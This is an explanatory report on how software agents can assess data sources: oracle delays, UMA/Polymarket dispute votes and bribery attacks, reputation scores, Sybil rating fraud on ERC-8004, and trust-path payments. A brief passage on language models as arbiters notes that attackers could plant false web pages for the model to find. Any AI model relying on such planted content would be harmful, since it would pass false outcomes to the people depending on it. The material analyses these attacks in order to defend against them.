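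An agent that accepted only prices less than 5 seconds old would have rejected about a fifth of them. This is a minor problem if the agent can ask again a moment later. Longer delays were rare, but on seven occasions the prices of all three currencies were more than a minute old at the same time, and the longest delay was 213 seconds. Kamat used free public connections, which may have caused some of the delays, but an agent that uses the same connections would have them too. Checking Pyth's bitcoin price against its ether price wouldn't reveal a delay that affects both, so the agent should check the timestamp and have a second oracle available.

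Delays also let other traders act before a feed updates. Chainlink runs separate feeds for different blockchains, which collect nearly the same data at nearly the same time but publish it at different times. *Signals and Spoils* (Sevim and Torres, 2026) studied the crash of 10 October 2025 and found that updates on one blockchain, Optimism, could predict the next updates on two others, Arbitrum and Base. A trader who sees the price of ether fall on the Optimism feed can prepare, before the Arbitrum feed updates, to buy borrowers' collateral cheaply on Arbitrum. On Aave, traders who sent transactions in anticipation of a price update made 831 such purchases that day, 39% of the total on the three blockchains.

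An agent can use the same signal to protect itself. If it is about to lend on Arbitrum and sees that the price on Optimism has just dropped, it can wait a few seconds for Arbitrum's feed to catch up.

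## Reports backed by money at stake

An agent can get a price from an exchange, but to learn whether a war has ended, it has to rely on someone who has read the evidence, and it needs a reason to believe that person's answer. One approach is to let strangers answer, require each of them to stake money, and take part of the stake from those who answer incorrectly. The contract that holds the stakes has no independent way to check the answers, so many designs treat the majority's answer as correct.

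### Paying voters to agree

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, describe an early example, Truthcoin, a 2014 design for a prediction market that decided outcomes by a vote with slashing. Paying people to match the majority can lead them to report the truth. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a bill became law, and each independently reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. If the others vote honestly, the majority will almost certainly be right, so a voter who wants to match it should check the evidence and vote honestly too.

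That reasoning assumes the other voters are honest. If everyone expected everyone else to vote yes regardless of the evidence, voting yes would pay just as well. Voting truthfully has an advantage only because voters can find the truth without consulting one another. When the evidence is unclear, much of that advantage disappears, and voters have to guess what the others will think.

A large token holder makes it easier to guess which answer will win. Suppose a small voter believes the correct answer is no, but expects yes to win with 60% probability because someone with a quarter of the votes supports it. Voting yes is then the better bet. If enough small voters reason this way, a holder with a quarter of the votes can decide the outcome.

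UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses for disputed bets, uses a secret ballot to make it harder for voters to copy each other. Voters submit scrambled votes and reveal them only after submissions close. However, Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, notes that token holders debate contested outcomes before they vote, so a large holder can tell the others how it plans to vote.

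### A bribe that can cost nothing

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to corrupt such a vote called the p + epsilon attack. Say that voters get $10 (the "p") for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes for a falsehood and ends up on the losing side. The extra dollar is the "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a small amount. A voter now faces these payments:

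| | The truth wins | The falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | $10 | $0 |
| Vote for the falsehood, no bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote for the falsehood, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, each voter earns more by voting for the falsehood, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, the falsehood wins, and the attacker owes nothing because the bribe is due only to those who vote for the falsehood and lose.

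The attacker has to make the promise believable, for example by locking the money in a contract that pays automatically. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote for the falsehood without it winning, so a deposit of $550 is enough. The voters could make the attacker pay the full $550 if exactly 50 took the bribe and the other 51 voted for the truth, but strangers would struggle to organise that.

The attack gets more expensive if voters have something else to lose. They may own tokens that would fall in value if people stopped trusting the vote, or somebody may be able to punish them afterwards.

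### How Polymarket settles a bet

UMA's optimistic oracle avoids most votes by accepting an answer that nobody disputes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructs the process from blockchain records. In outline, it works like this:

1. Polymarket's contract sends UMA a question, along with the rules for answering it.
2. A proposer submits an answer and a bond, typically $750. The answer can be yes, no or an even split.
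3. For the next few hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
4. The first dispute cancels the request and starts a new one, so a single frivolous objection doesn't hold up the market for days.
5. If someone disputes the new proposal too, UMA's token holders vote over two or three days. Each staked token counts as one vote, and an answer needs 65% to win.
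6. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winning side, and Polymarket's contract pays the bettors.

Voters can also decide that a proposal came too early, in which case the market stays open.

Step 2 is no longer always open to everyone. In 2025 UMA introduced a managed version of its oracle, which lets whoever manages a request accept proposals only from a list of approved proposers. Nechepurenko points out that Polymarket's help page still says anyone can propose. The list should reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't affect who votes on disputes that get that far.

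Nechepurenko counts 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, a rate of about 1%. The total is still growing, and by June 2026 *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found usable data on 3,029 challenged markets.

A low dispute rate doesn't prove that the undisputed answers are right. If a successful disputer gets half of the proposer's bond, someone with no bet in the market risks $750 to gain $375, so disputing is worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds confident of winning. Bettors who would lose money from a false answer have a much stronger reason to object. An undisputed answer is therefore better evidence in a busy market than in one that nobody is watching.

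Most disputes that reach a vote are about timing. Liu and colleagues looked at 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% resolved as "too early", 25% as yes, 19% as no and 2% as unknown. A proposer who answers a day too soon may be careless rather than dishonest.

The rules can also change after people have bet. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that market creators added on the blockchain, most of them after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer. An agent that bets on these markets, or uses their results, should check for clarifications again before it acts.

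### What the stake has to cover

A vote is secure against bribery and manipulation if whoever controls it would forfeit more by lying than they could gain. Liu and colleagues turn this into a minimum stake. If $\pi$ is the most that a false outcome could earn and $\alpha$ is the share of votes that decides the result, the total stake behind the vote must be at least

$$r = \frac{\pi}{\alpha}$$

For UMA, $\alpha$ is 0.65. If an attacker could gain $10 million, the voters need a combined stake of $15.4 million, because 65% of that is $10 million.

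A market's open interest, the value of the positions still open, is the most that a false outcome can redirect within the market. News reports usually give trading volume instead, which is the wrong number to use for $\pi$. Suppose one trader pays $500 for 1,000 yes shares and another pays $500 for 1,000 no shares. The contract now holds $1,000, which will go to whoever owns the winning shares. If the yes shares then change hands 20 times at about 50 cents each, volume rises by $10,000, but open interest is still $1,000.

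An attacker may be able to buy a large part of a prediction market's potential payout cheaply. Once everyone can see that the answer is no, yes shares might sell for 2 cents each. If two million are available at that price, they cost $40,000 and pay $2 million if the vote wrongly settles on yes.

Liu and colleagues compared the open interest in the 3,029 challenged markets with what UMA's voters had staked at the time. In 24 of them, the required stake exceeded the voters' total stake. The dollar value of UMA's voting stake has also fallen. On some dates it was too small to cover a market with $5 million of open interest, which means it was below about $7.7 million.

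That test favors UMA because it treats each market separately, even though the same tokens back every simultaneous vote. It also leaves out side bets and contracts elsewhere that pay out on the same result.

A bigger problem is that UMA's rules don't make a dishonest majority forfeit its stake. UMA treats whatever the majority votes for as the correct answer, so the attackers keep their tokens and collect a penalty from the honest minority. Their main loss would come from a fall in the token's price. Attackers who hold $10 million of tokens and gain $8 million from a false outcome still make $3 million overall if the price halves. They would lose money only if the price fell by more than 80%.

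### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Malwa reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the implied probability of yes jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Someone had proposed yes as the outcome, others had disputed it, and UMA's token holders had voted for yes.

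Many users accused a large token holder of manipulating the vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* also attributes the result to one holder who cast many yes votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against "the expectations of our users and our clarification", in which it had said it was too early to settle. But it refused to give refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure".

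Others replied that there had been no attack and that voters had merely followed their incentives by choosing the answer they expected to win. Both accounts could be true, since one holder could have voted yes to win a bet and the rest could have joined in to avoid a penalty. To prove manipulation, an investigator would need to show that the holder had bet on yes or was working for someone who had.

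Whether someone bribed the voters matters for deciding whom to blame, but the absence of a bribe should hardly reassure an agent that uses the results. If voters can settle on a false answer without being bribed, the agent can't assume that an answer is safe just because no one had much to gain from corrupting it.

### What "permanent" meant

The evidence in the Ukraine case was fairly clear. In June 2026 token holders had a harder question to decide, whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal". Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) put the trading at more than $345 million. That figure is the trading volume across several contracts with different deadlines, so the amount that depended on the vote was probably much smaller.

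Both governments announced an agreement over the weekend before the largest contract's 15 June deadline. The contract's rules required a lasting end to hostilities and excluded temporary deals. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that the memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed both sides to negotiating a final agreement within 60 days. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters two days after the deadline, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them."

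The losing bettors also objected to the timing. Ynetnews reports that the rules for the 15 June contract required an official signing, or announcements from both governments that they had signed, and that the official signing took place on 17 June. This objection seems stronger than the one about permanence, because the memorandum did use the word "permanent", while saying that a deal is complete does not quite mean that anyone has signed it.

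UMA's voters chose yes, and Polymarket paid out accordingly. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and found that the seven largest of 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and all chose yes. Aganihu also linked at least three wallets that had bet on yes to votes for yes. UMA has no way to prevent people from voting on outcomes they have bet on.

The numbers don't quite support Ynetnews's conclusion that seven voters effectively decided the outcome. Those seven held 50.3% of the vote, enough to block any other answer but not to reach the required 65% on their own. During the voting, The Block found that more than 99% of the votes so far were for yes. If the final count was similar, about 98% of the votes outside the top seven were also for yes. The count can't show how many of those voters had read the memorandum and how many just expected the large holders to win.

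Early in July, Ynetnews reported that the United States and Iran had continued to attack each other. If a shipping insurer's agent had taken the contract's "yes" result as proof that the war was over and cut premiums for the Strait of Hormuz, it would have made a costly mistake, even if the voters had read the rules correctly. The contract covered what the two governments had agreed to, not whether they would stop fighting.

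In another dispute, from earlier in June, a contract's result also differed from the fact it seemed to be about. Polymarket users had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May. Strategy sold some in May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline, and UMA's voters chose "no". Two traders sued Polymarket in July. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reports that their case relies on Strategy's official filing, which disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoin. An agent that used the market's result to check the company's accounts would have wrongly recorded that Strategy sold nothing.

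### Adding a second review

Liu and colleagues propose a system that keeps the vote but lets a reviewer punish voters who lie. Proposals and disputes work much as they do now. When a market goes to a vote, the system uses the market's open interest to estimate what an attacker could gain, then calculates the stake it needs. It announces a reward for voting, and voters choose how much stake to commit. The vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.

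The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the winning voters' stakes stay locked for a while (48 hours in Liu and colleagues' simulation). During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the voters lied, they lose their stakes, and the money compensates the bettors they cheated. The reviewer can't reverse the original payout.

The reviewer defeats the cheap version of the p + epsilon bribe. A voter who accepts the bribe expects to lose the whole stake when the reviewer steps in, so the attacker must offer more than the stake and pay even if the falsehood wins.

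Voters may commit the same stake to several markets at once, so the system also has to avoid counting it twice. Suppose that voter $i$ has a total stake of $\sigma_i$ and commits $w_{ij}$ of it to market $j$, where all voters together commit $W_j$. The system assigns each voter a share of the stake $r_j$ that the market requires, and checks that the voter can cover all of these shares:

$$\sum_j r_j \frac{w_{ij}}{W_j} \leq \sigma_i$$

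For example, a voter with $1 million could be the only backer of one market that requires $600,000, but not of two, because two would require $1.2 million.

Colluding voters lose at least as much as they gain, however many markets they attack together. To corrupt market $j$, they need at least $\alpha W_j$ of the committed stake. Charging them $r_j/W_j$ for each dollar they use gives a total of at least $\alpha r_j$, which equals $\pi_j$, the most they could gain from that market. The check above ensures that no voter's charges add up to more than the stake the system can take, so it can collect them in full.

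### Paying for the work of checking

Voters also need a reason to spend time on the evidence. Liu and colleagues propose paying a fixed sum for each market, divided among the voters in proportion to their stakes. In one of their examples, a voter with a stake of 100 would need 90 cents to cover the cost of checking, and a voter with a stake of 1,000 would need $5. A fixed reward of $1 would attract only the first voter, whose stake is more than the 10 the market requires. If the system instead paid a set rate per unit of stake, the lowest rate that would attract anyone is half a cent, which would bring in the second voter at a cost of $5.

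They simulated the rewards using real open interest and real UMA stakes, but had to assume what checking costs. An average of 20 cents represents a language model doing the work, while $1 and $4 represent about five and 20 minutes of a person's time at $12 an hour. They also simulated a more cautious method that handles all the markets in a voting round together:

| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward that covers 99% of single markets | Median reward for a whole round | Reward that covers 99% of rounds |
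|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $20 | $2.53 | $200 |
| $1 | $120 | $12.64 | $1,002 |
| $4 | $480 | $50.53 | $4,009 |

Even at $4, one forfeited $750 bond would pay for almost any single market. But 20 minutes is probably not enough for a case like the Iran memorandum, where a careful voter would have to compare the contract's rules with a diplomatic text and several official statements.

The rewards are low partly because the system often needs only one or a few large voters per market. That saves money, but without many people looking at the evidence, honesty depends almost entirely on the threat of losing the stake.

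The simulation also assumes that every voter has paid to check the evidence and knows the right answer. It doesn't include voters who skip this work and copy a large holder, as the Ukraine voters may have done. The reviewer would discourage copying a lie, but copying a usually honest holder would still be an easy way to earn the reward.

### Who checks the reviewer

The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer always decides correctly. Liu and colleagues don't say who the reviewer should be. If it were another group of token holders, an attacker could try to corrupt that vote as well. If it were Polymarket, bettors would have to trust the company that runs the market.

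An attacker who can bribe the reviewer no longer risks forfeiting millions of dollars of stake. The voters can lie, collect their winnings and get their stakes back. A corrupt reviewer could also threaten honest voters with a penalty, and might then get the answer it wanted without the attacker buying any tokens. Even if the reviewer is honest, voters have an incentive to predict its opinion, so the reviewer effectively decides the answer whenever it and the voters might disagree.

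A good argument for the design is still that the reviewer would hear few cases, so a platform could afford experts in the subject who put their names to their decisions and publish their reasons. A bettor can sue a named panel much more easily than the anonymous owner of a wallet. The design helps least in the largest markets, though, because it can send a market straight to the reviewer when the voters don't have enough stake to cover it. The markets most tempting to attack could then have no stake behind them.

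Liu and colleagues also leave out ambiguous markets, because a reviewer can't fairly punish someone for choosing one of two reasonable readings. Their examples are the Strategy bet and a market on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit, which depended on what counts as a suit. Their design could have punished the vote on the Ukraine mineral deal, but it wouldn't have settled the argument about "permanent". Polymarket might have settled it by specifying in advance how to treat an interim agreement.

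### Language models as arbiters

A language model has no tokens to protect and doesn't need to guess how a large holder will vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They then measured how often it agreed with UMA's final decision:

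| Model | Agreement with UMA |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, not accuracy, so a model that answered yes to the Ukraine question would score a point for repeating a mistake. The 27 markets where DeepSeek's model disagreed with UMA are the most interesting, because either the model or the voters were wrong or the question had no clear answer. Someone would have to examine each case to find out which.

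The scores may also be too high. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a web search can still return a page that gives the result. They don't report how well a simple rule, such as always answering no, would have done. But all five models are now well behind the best available, so a new test could give quite different results.

The researchers also asked four models to predict from a market's rules and dates whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets had been disputed, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 57%, and GPT-4o got only 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording of the rules. This fits the large share of UMA votes that end in "too early", though a better model might notice ambiguities that these four missed.

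Replacing UMA's voters with a model would give attackers a new target, because they could plant false pages for it to find. It is safer for an agent to use a model to check a proposed answer while it is still open to dispute. The agent can give the model the contract's exact rules, any clarifications and the original documents, and ask for an answer before showing it the proposal. If the model's answer differs from the proposed one, the agent should hold its payment and, if enough money is at stake, pass the case to a person who can decide whether to post a bond and dispute the proposal.

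## Reputation scores

UMA's voters have tokens at stake, but most data sources put up no deposit. A weather service or price feed that misleads an agent usually loses customers at most. A reputation system makes that loss more likely by collecting reports of each source's behavior and showing the result to potential customers. In the version that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe in a survey of the field, the two parties to a deal rate each other afterwards, and the system combines the ratings into a score for each party.

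### Turning a history into a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that is still a good starting point. If a source has given $r$ good readings and $s$ bad ones, its score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

An agent can calculate a source's reputation score by adding one to its number of good readings and dividing by its total number of readings plus two. The score estimates the probability that the next reading will be good. Seven good readings and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. The added numbers have the same effect as one imaginary good reading and one imaginary bad one, so a source with no history scores 0.5, and a single good reading raises that only to 0.67.

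Sources change, so old evidence should count for less. Each time a rating arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new rating:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{old}} + \text{latest good}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{old}} + \text{latest bad}$$

Suppose a feed is right 100 times in a row and then gives seven bad readings. Under the plain formula, its score is still 101/109, or 0.93. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, its score drops from 0.92 to 0.48. The drawback of such a short memory is that no score can rise above 0.92, so a feed with 10,000 good readings gets about the same score as one with 100.

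Jøsang and Ismail also let a rating count for more if the deal was large or the rater has a good record. In their formula, a good rating from someone with five good ratings and no bad ones counts as about 0.6 of a rating, and one from a newcomer with no ratings counts as zero.

An agent can keep these totals itself for any source whose readings it can check later. For a source it has never used, it needs other people's ratings, and some of those people may work for the source.

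### Weighting raters by their own standing

EigenTrust gives more influence to raters who have high scores themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where malicious users passed off fake files as real ones. They assumed that participants who deal honestly will usually rate honestly too.

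Each participant $i$ counts its good dealings with participant $j$, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative result with zero. Dividing by $i$'s total for everyone gives $c_{ij}$, the share of $i$'s trust that goes to $j$. Because the shares add up to 1, nobody gains influence by handing out thousands of ratings. The score of participant $j$ is then

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

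Here $p_j$ is positive only for a few participants whom the designers trust in advance, and $a$ is the fraction of all trust that they receive automatically. The scores depend on one another, so a computer starts with a guess and recalculates the scores until they settle. In a test with 1,000 participants, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Take three honest data services, A, B and C, with $a$ at 0.2 and A trusted in advance. A gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C, B gives all of its trust to C, and C gives all of its trust to A. A fraudster then opens a service called X and treats C well enough to get a quarter of C's trust. Finally, the fraudster adds a fake customer, Y, and has X and Y give each other all their trust:

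| | Before X arrives | X wins a quarter of C's trust | X and Y also trust each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| B | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 28% | 23% |
| X | – | 6% | 13% |
| Y | – | – | 10% |

Adding Y more than doubles X's score. But a thousand more fakes would only split the same 23% among more names, because when $a$ is 0.2, a closed group of fakes can hold at most four times the trust that honest participants give it. If C had given X no trust, X and Y would both score zero, however highly they rated each other.

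Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which up to 70% of participants always sent fake files. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake, and most of those came from honest users' mistakes. The simulation assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In the full design, participants compute one another's scores and settle differences by majority vote, so a group making up more than 40% of the network could alter the scores. The method also fails if a participant trusted in advance is dishonest.

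### The limit on any reputation

A self-interested source stays honest only while the one-off gain from lying is below the future income it would lose. Suppose a source earns a profit of $100 a day and values each day's income at 99% of the previous day's, a discount factor of 0.99. If a lie would end its business tomorrow, it would lose

$$100 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = 100 \times \frac{0.99}{1-0.99} = \$9{,}900$$

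A perfect score doesn't raise this limit. If the source can gain $50,000 by misreporting one price, it has a reason to lie however good its record is.

The limit falls if customers might not notice the lie. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the source risks only $4,950. The limit falls much further for a source that is about to close anyway. If the source would also lose a deposit through slashing, the limit rises by the amount of that deposit.

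### Attacks on ratings

Jøsang and Ismail recount an early eBay case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase was due to go through.

A few accounts praising each other is a small Sybil attack, and software makes it easy to do this with thousands of accounts. The same accounts can also give a competitor bad ratings.

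Reputations built on honest small sales are harder to guard against because the ratings are genuine. A seller with 200 good $5 deals has a beta score of 0.995, but that is weak evidence about a $5,000 deal. An agent can correct for this by dividing the total value of the past deals by the value of the deal on offer. The 200 small deals add up to $1,000, or 0.2 of a $5,000 deal, so the score becomes 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, barely above the 0.5 of a seller with no history.

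A cheat can also return under a new name. Under the beta formula, anyone with a score below 0.5 gains by doing this. Changing names also weakens the income limit. If the source in the example could rebuild its business under a new name after 30 days without income, lying would cost it about $2,600 instead of $9,900. EigenTrust removes the advantage by starting newcomers at zero, but then nobody would ever choose the honest ones. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had users pick a zero-score participant 10% of the time. That may be acceptable for a music file, but an agent about to make a large payment should test newcomers on readings it can check.

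When buyers and sellers rate each other, a seller can retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one. Buyers who expect this withhold bad ratings, and the seller's score stays too high. To prevent this, eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers in 2008. Another solution is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them.

### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which software agents sign up and rate one another. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. An identity registry lists each agent and links to a file describing its services, and a reputation registry stores the ratings. The standard also describes a third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had launched one on these blockchains when researchers examined the system.

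*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published in June 2026, draws on every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May, along with the linked files. It also records what each rating cost in fees and looks for x402 payments to the agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
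| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the researchers counted services listed in an agent's file, so the share that work could be lower.

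The ratings would be hard to use even if they were all honest. Reviewers can attach any label and almost any number, so the registry mixes scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. Its built-in summary is a plain average, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but one extra top rating would still be enough to raise the typical agent's average above 90.

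Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get around that by opening a new wallet. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses.

So far there is little money to protect. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

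ERC-8004's designers never presented the average as a measure of trust. The standard warns about Sybil attacks, and its summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to include. The designers expected other services to emerge that would rate the reviewers, but the study found that these services did not yet exist.

### How the flagging works

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay the fee for a rating. The researchers looked up who had first sent each reviewer that money, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same wallet, even across different blockchains.

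This rule can flag unrelated people. If two strangers buy their first ether from the same exchange, and the exchange sends it to them from the same wallet, they share a first funder. The study excludes smart contracts as funders but does not mention excluding exchange wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be ordinary customers of a large exchange.

The rule can also miss coordination, because a careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different place. It also skips the kind of wallets involved in one of the study's clearest examples of coordination. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents. Afterward, 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. The researchers found the group by tracing who had operated the contract.

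Wallets' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there, and 73% of them were exactly 70. Unconnected customers of an exchange could share a funder, but they would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Coordinated ratings aren't always dishonest, since a company that tests agents automatically might use 20 wallets. The flagged ratings also didn't always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

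The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore rough estimates. Even so, an agent has good reason to ignore the average scores, because they are easy to change and few of the ratings come with evidence that a transaction took place.

### Ratings backed by payments or tests

The study recommends that every rating refer to a verifiable payment or completed task. ERC-8004 already has an optional field for proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a claimed payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The registry would need to confirm that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it.

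Even a confirmed payment is weak evidence that a review is genuine, because the owner may be paying itself. The owner can send $100 from one wallet to another, leave a glowing review and send the money back, losing only the fees. The study also suggests limiting the influence of each reviewer and each funder, and requiring a larger stake for more influential ratings.

A payment can show that a deal took place, but not that the data was correct. Some oracle networks measure correctness by whether a participant agrees with the others. In *DeepThought* (Di Gennaro, Italiano and colleagues, 2022), a voter's reputation rises by one point for matching the final outcome and falls by one for missing it. A voter with 100 points has ten times the influence of a newcomer with the same stake. An honest voter who disagrees with a mistaken majority therefore loses influence over the next vote.

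*DecTest* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2024) proposes mixing secret test questions with known answers into the routine questions sent to oracle nodes. In a simulation of 500 nodes, a measure of the data's deviation from the truth was 61.4% lower than with an earlier method. The dishonest nodes misbehaved 80% of the time, which made them easy to catch. A node that answers every routine question correctly and lies only once, when a large sum of money depends on the answer, would probably pass every test.

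### Paying along trust paths

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) replaces the public score with a limit on how much money agents can have at risk. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others it knows. A payment can go ahead only if there is enough unused trust along a chain of agents from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose Emma's agent wants to pay Carl's agent $5 but has never dealt with it. Emma's agent trusts Ben's, which trusts Carl's, and each link has at least $5 unused. The system works like this:

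1. A smart contract checks both links, sends the $5 to Carl's agent and reserves $5 of trust on each link, so that no other payment can use it.
2. If Emma's agent reports that the service was good, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $5 from Emma's agent to Carl's.
3. If the report is neutral, or no report arrives in time, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds nothing.
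4. If the report is bad, the contract permanently deletes the reserved $5 from both links.

Fake identities give a fraudster little advantage here. If honest agents have two links to the fraudster's group, worth $10 each, they can have at most $20 at risk in that group at any moment. The fraudster can create 10,000 accounts that trust one another with millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of those two links. When Zhang and colleagues tested up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, whereas under a simple policy that counted good ratings, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

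Newcomers can buy their first link from a "TrustRoot", an agent the system assumes is honest. A link worth $50 costs a non-refundable $50, so a fraudster pays as much to join as the first theft could bring in. Retaliation is also limited, because a seller's bad report can reduce only the trust that seller extended to the buyer.

A malicious buyer can still delete trust between honest agents by leaving unfair bad reports. The buyer first has to pay honest sellers to get a link into the honest group. If chains can have at most six links, each dollar paid this way can delete up to $5 of trust.

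The limit on losses applies only at a given moment. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the contract frees the trust and the fraudster can use it again. A patient fraudster can also earn more trust through honest sales, as the eBay sellers did. The scheme also depends on honest TrustRoots, as EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted participants.

For now, too few agents are connected for this to work widely. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum payments between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. They sampled 100 payment requests, none worth more than about $12. The network couldn't support 44 of them even with no limit on the number or length of the chains. With the loosest limits they tested, 50 went through. In a larger and denser artificial network, nearly all did. Approving a payment over a direct link cost between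 4 and 21 cents, which is cheap for a $50 service but too much for a one-cent price quote.

AgentValve limits the money an agent pays to a dishonest seller, but not the losses from acting on the seller's data. An agent might pay one cent for price data and then lend $100,000 based on it. To protect the loan, the agent would have to count the full $100,000 against the trust available, and few sources would have trust links that large.

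### Scores that depend on who is asking

AgentValve assesses the same seller differently for each buyer, because each buyer has different links. Jøsang and Ismail likewise treat a reputation as one party's view of another and reject the idea of an objective one. Personalized reputations make fake ratings less useful, since an agent gives little weight to praise from strangers it has no reason to trust.

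It also helps against a source that treats one customer differently. In the KelpDAO theft, the altered nodes lied only to the verifier and gave everyone else correct data, so a public score would have stayed high throughout. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each participant blend the public score $t$ with its own trust $c$:

$$t_{\text{personal}} = d\,t + (1-d)\,c$$

If a source has a public score of 30% and the agent's own trust in it is zero, setting $d$, the weight on the public score, to 0.5 gives the source a combined score of 15%. A new agent has little experience, so it should start with $d$ close to 1 and lower it as its own records grow. The agent's own trust scores protect it only if it finds out which readings were false.

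## Estimating reliability from agreement and disagreement

An agent often never finds out which of its readings were false. It may have only its sources' conflicting reports, with no correct answers to check them against. Truth discovery algorithms use the pattern of agreement among the reports to estimate both the right answers and the accuracy of each source.

### The basic loop

Most of these algorithms follow the procedure that Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) set out in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*:

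1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by how often it gave the chosen answers, and turn the score into a new weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The first round is an ordinary majority vote. In later rounds, one source with a good score can outweigh two with poor scores.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene used agreement and disagreement to estimate the reliability of anaesthetists who had graded patients' fitness for surgery. Nobody knew the patients' true grades, so Dawid and Skene estimated those together with a table of error rates for each doctor, showing, for example, how often the doctor gave grade 2 to a patient whose true grade was 1.

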